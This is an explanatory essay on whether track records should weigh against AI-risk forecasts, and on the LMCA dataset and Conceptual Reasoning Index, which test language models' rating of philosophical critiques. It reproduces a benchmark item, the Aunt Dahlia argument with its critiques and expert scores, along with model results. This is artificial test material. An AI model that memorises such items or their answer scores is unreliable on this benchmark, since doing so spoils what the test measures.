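In 2022, people working on AI risk used track records to argue about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger, which were far higher than most of theirs. He had developed many of the early arguments and had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone. But a critic listed predictions from earlier in his career that seemed dramatic and overconfident, including his belief as a young man that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. The critic concluded that these predictions at least offset his experience and early contributions, so his estimates deserved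 no more weight than those of other established researchers.

The critic later conceded that this conclusion needed more support and explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind, which he had called cherry-picked at the time. A list of wrong predictions without a count of the correct ones can make almost anyone look unreliable, just as a perfect score can make a lucky guesser look competent if we don't know how many people were guessing. Even so, the nanotechnology example seems relevant because that prediction closely resembles the one now in dispute.

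Defenders answered that a mixed record comes with being early, and that most people with a cleaner record had never made a large claim, often because they had not come up with the ideas. Scoring people on their public statements also favours those who mostly repeat what others think. Suppose Yudkowsky's own arguments make him 90 per cent confident in a claim, but he would say 50 after allowing for other people's disagreement. If he publishes the first number, he may look badly calibrated, but readers learn more about his arguments from it than they would from the second.

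The two sides used Yudkowsky's record for different purposes. It may be good evidence that he produces ideas worth examining but poor evidence that his probabilities are accurate. The critic accepted that Yudkowsky was innovative, but thought that people in the field had moved beyond asking whether AI risk deserved attention and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 or 99 per cent. That reply seems right for anyone estimating the risk, but someone deciding what to read has less reason to care about the failed predictions, since a reader can judge an argument without trusting its author's forecasts.

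### Rating arguments directly

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, have turned this last idea into a test for language models. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define *conceptual* questions as those with no accessible true answer and no accepted method of finding one, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. They think people can agree on how good an argument is more easily than on its conclusion. For instance, people who disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most good overall, can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is irrelevant to a version of the theory limited to finite cases.

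Each item in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contains a position and a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on its clarity, how much of what it claims is correct, how central its target is to the position, and how successfully it attacks that target. They also note irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to one issue, and give an overall rating.

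In one item, the position is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise has a moral implication, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

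Both critiques correctly conclude that the argument relies on an unstated moral premise, but only one gives a sound reason. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the other critique a score of 0.9.

To find out whether ratings depend on the rater, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters largely agreed even about a critique whose conclusion some of them accepted and others rejected. Three large disagreements remained, over how to read a text, how convincing an imagined case was, and whether a position had already allowed for the objection. The agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who talk for hours can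 converge for social reasons despite such instructions. But even before the discussion, the raters were closer to the final average than GPT-5, the best model at the time.

### What a model's score means

LMCA has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 expert ratings. As Epoch AI explains, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If x is a model's rating of a critique, y is the experts' rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all critiques, the correlation is

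r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Two sets of ratings have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall together in a straight line, even if they aren't equal. If experts rate three critiques 0, 0.5 and 1 and a model rates them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is 1, although the model rates the worst critique only 0.2 below the best. A high score therefore shows that a model can rank critiques as the experts do, but not that it can identify a bad one.

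The researchers estimate from the agreement between raters that even an ideal judge's correlation with the expert ratings would be only about 0.85, because the ratings are noisy. On the simplest model, in which each rating is the critique's true quality plus random error, about 72 per cent of the variation in ratings (0.85 squared) would come from quality and the rest from error.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA counts for 60 per cent of the index, and a test of logical consistency counts for 20 per cent. The consistency test checks, for instance, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. An inconsistency, like a wrong answer, proves that there is a mistake somewhere, and finding one doesn't require an answer key. Passing the test proves much less, because answers can be consistent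 with each other and still be wrong.

The remaining 20 per cent comes from 407 questions on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. According to Epoch AI, these have objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions ask which side a model takes on matters that decision theorists dispute. These don't count towards the index, so a model can get full marks whichever side it takes. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the scored questions correctly.

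On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6 out of 100 (±2.1). The estimated ceiling is about 91. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues report that the best models are still well below LMCA's ceiling of 85, and loosely expect them to start approaching it in about a year.

In the 2025 experiments, turning on a model's "thinking" mode, or using a version of the model trained for it, sometimes improved its rankings and sometimes made them worse, usually only slightly. Cooper and colleagues suspected that developers had mostly trained this mode on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the benefit did not carry over to philosophy. Models also reasoned step by step in their replies without the mode, so the comparison does not show that written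 reasoning is useless here, and the researchers believe that longer reasoning can help. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked critiques somewhat better when it reasoned first than when it rated them immediately.

### What agreement with a few raters can show

A model may agree with the raters without following the arguments. In the 2025 version of the dataset, critiques by models were mostly weak, and long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. A model could do fairly well by recognizing who wrote each critique. Neither the model nor the human raters saw the source, but the raters could often guess it.

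*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested for this with a small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29 per cent of those written by models, but to only 10 per cent of those written by people. After training on expert ratings, it rated none of these critiques that highly. Its overall improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not merely memorized their phrasing. They note that it could still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. A stronger check would be to change one essential step of a critique, such as which of Aunt Dahlia's premises it attacks, while keeping the style the same.

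Even if a model follows the arguments, its score shows only that it judges them as these raters do. Emery Cooper, the lead author, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other people's ratings can reveal her random errors but not a mistake that all the raters share. The ceiling of 0.85 has the same limitation, because it comes from agreement among the raters. If they all undervalued a certain kind of objection, a model would score higher by copying their mistake than by valuing the objection correctly.

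Rating arguments doesn't entirely avoid the contested questions either. Some positions depend on whether God exists, and a critique may consist simply of denying that he does. To rate that critique's strength or correctness, raters have to take a side, so they are again judging by their own beliefs. Believing a conclusion can also make the argument for it seem better, as the Plymouth students showed. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences over conclusions, but they accept that other raters might have produced a different result. A group that included religious philosophers, committed utilitarians and people who think AI risk is exaggerated would better test whether opponents can agree on which arguments are good.
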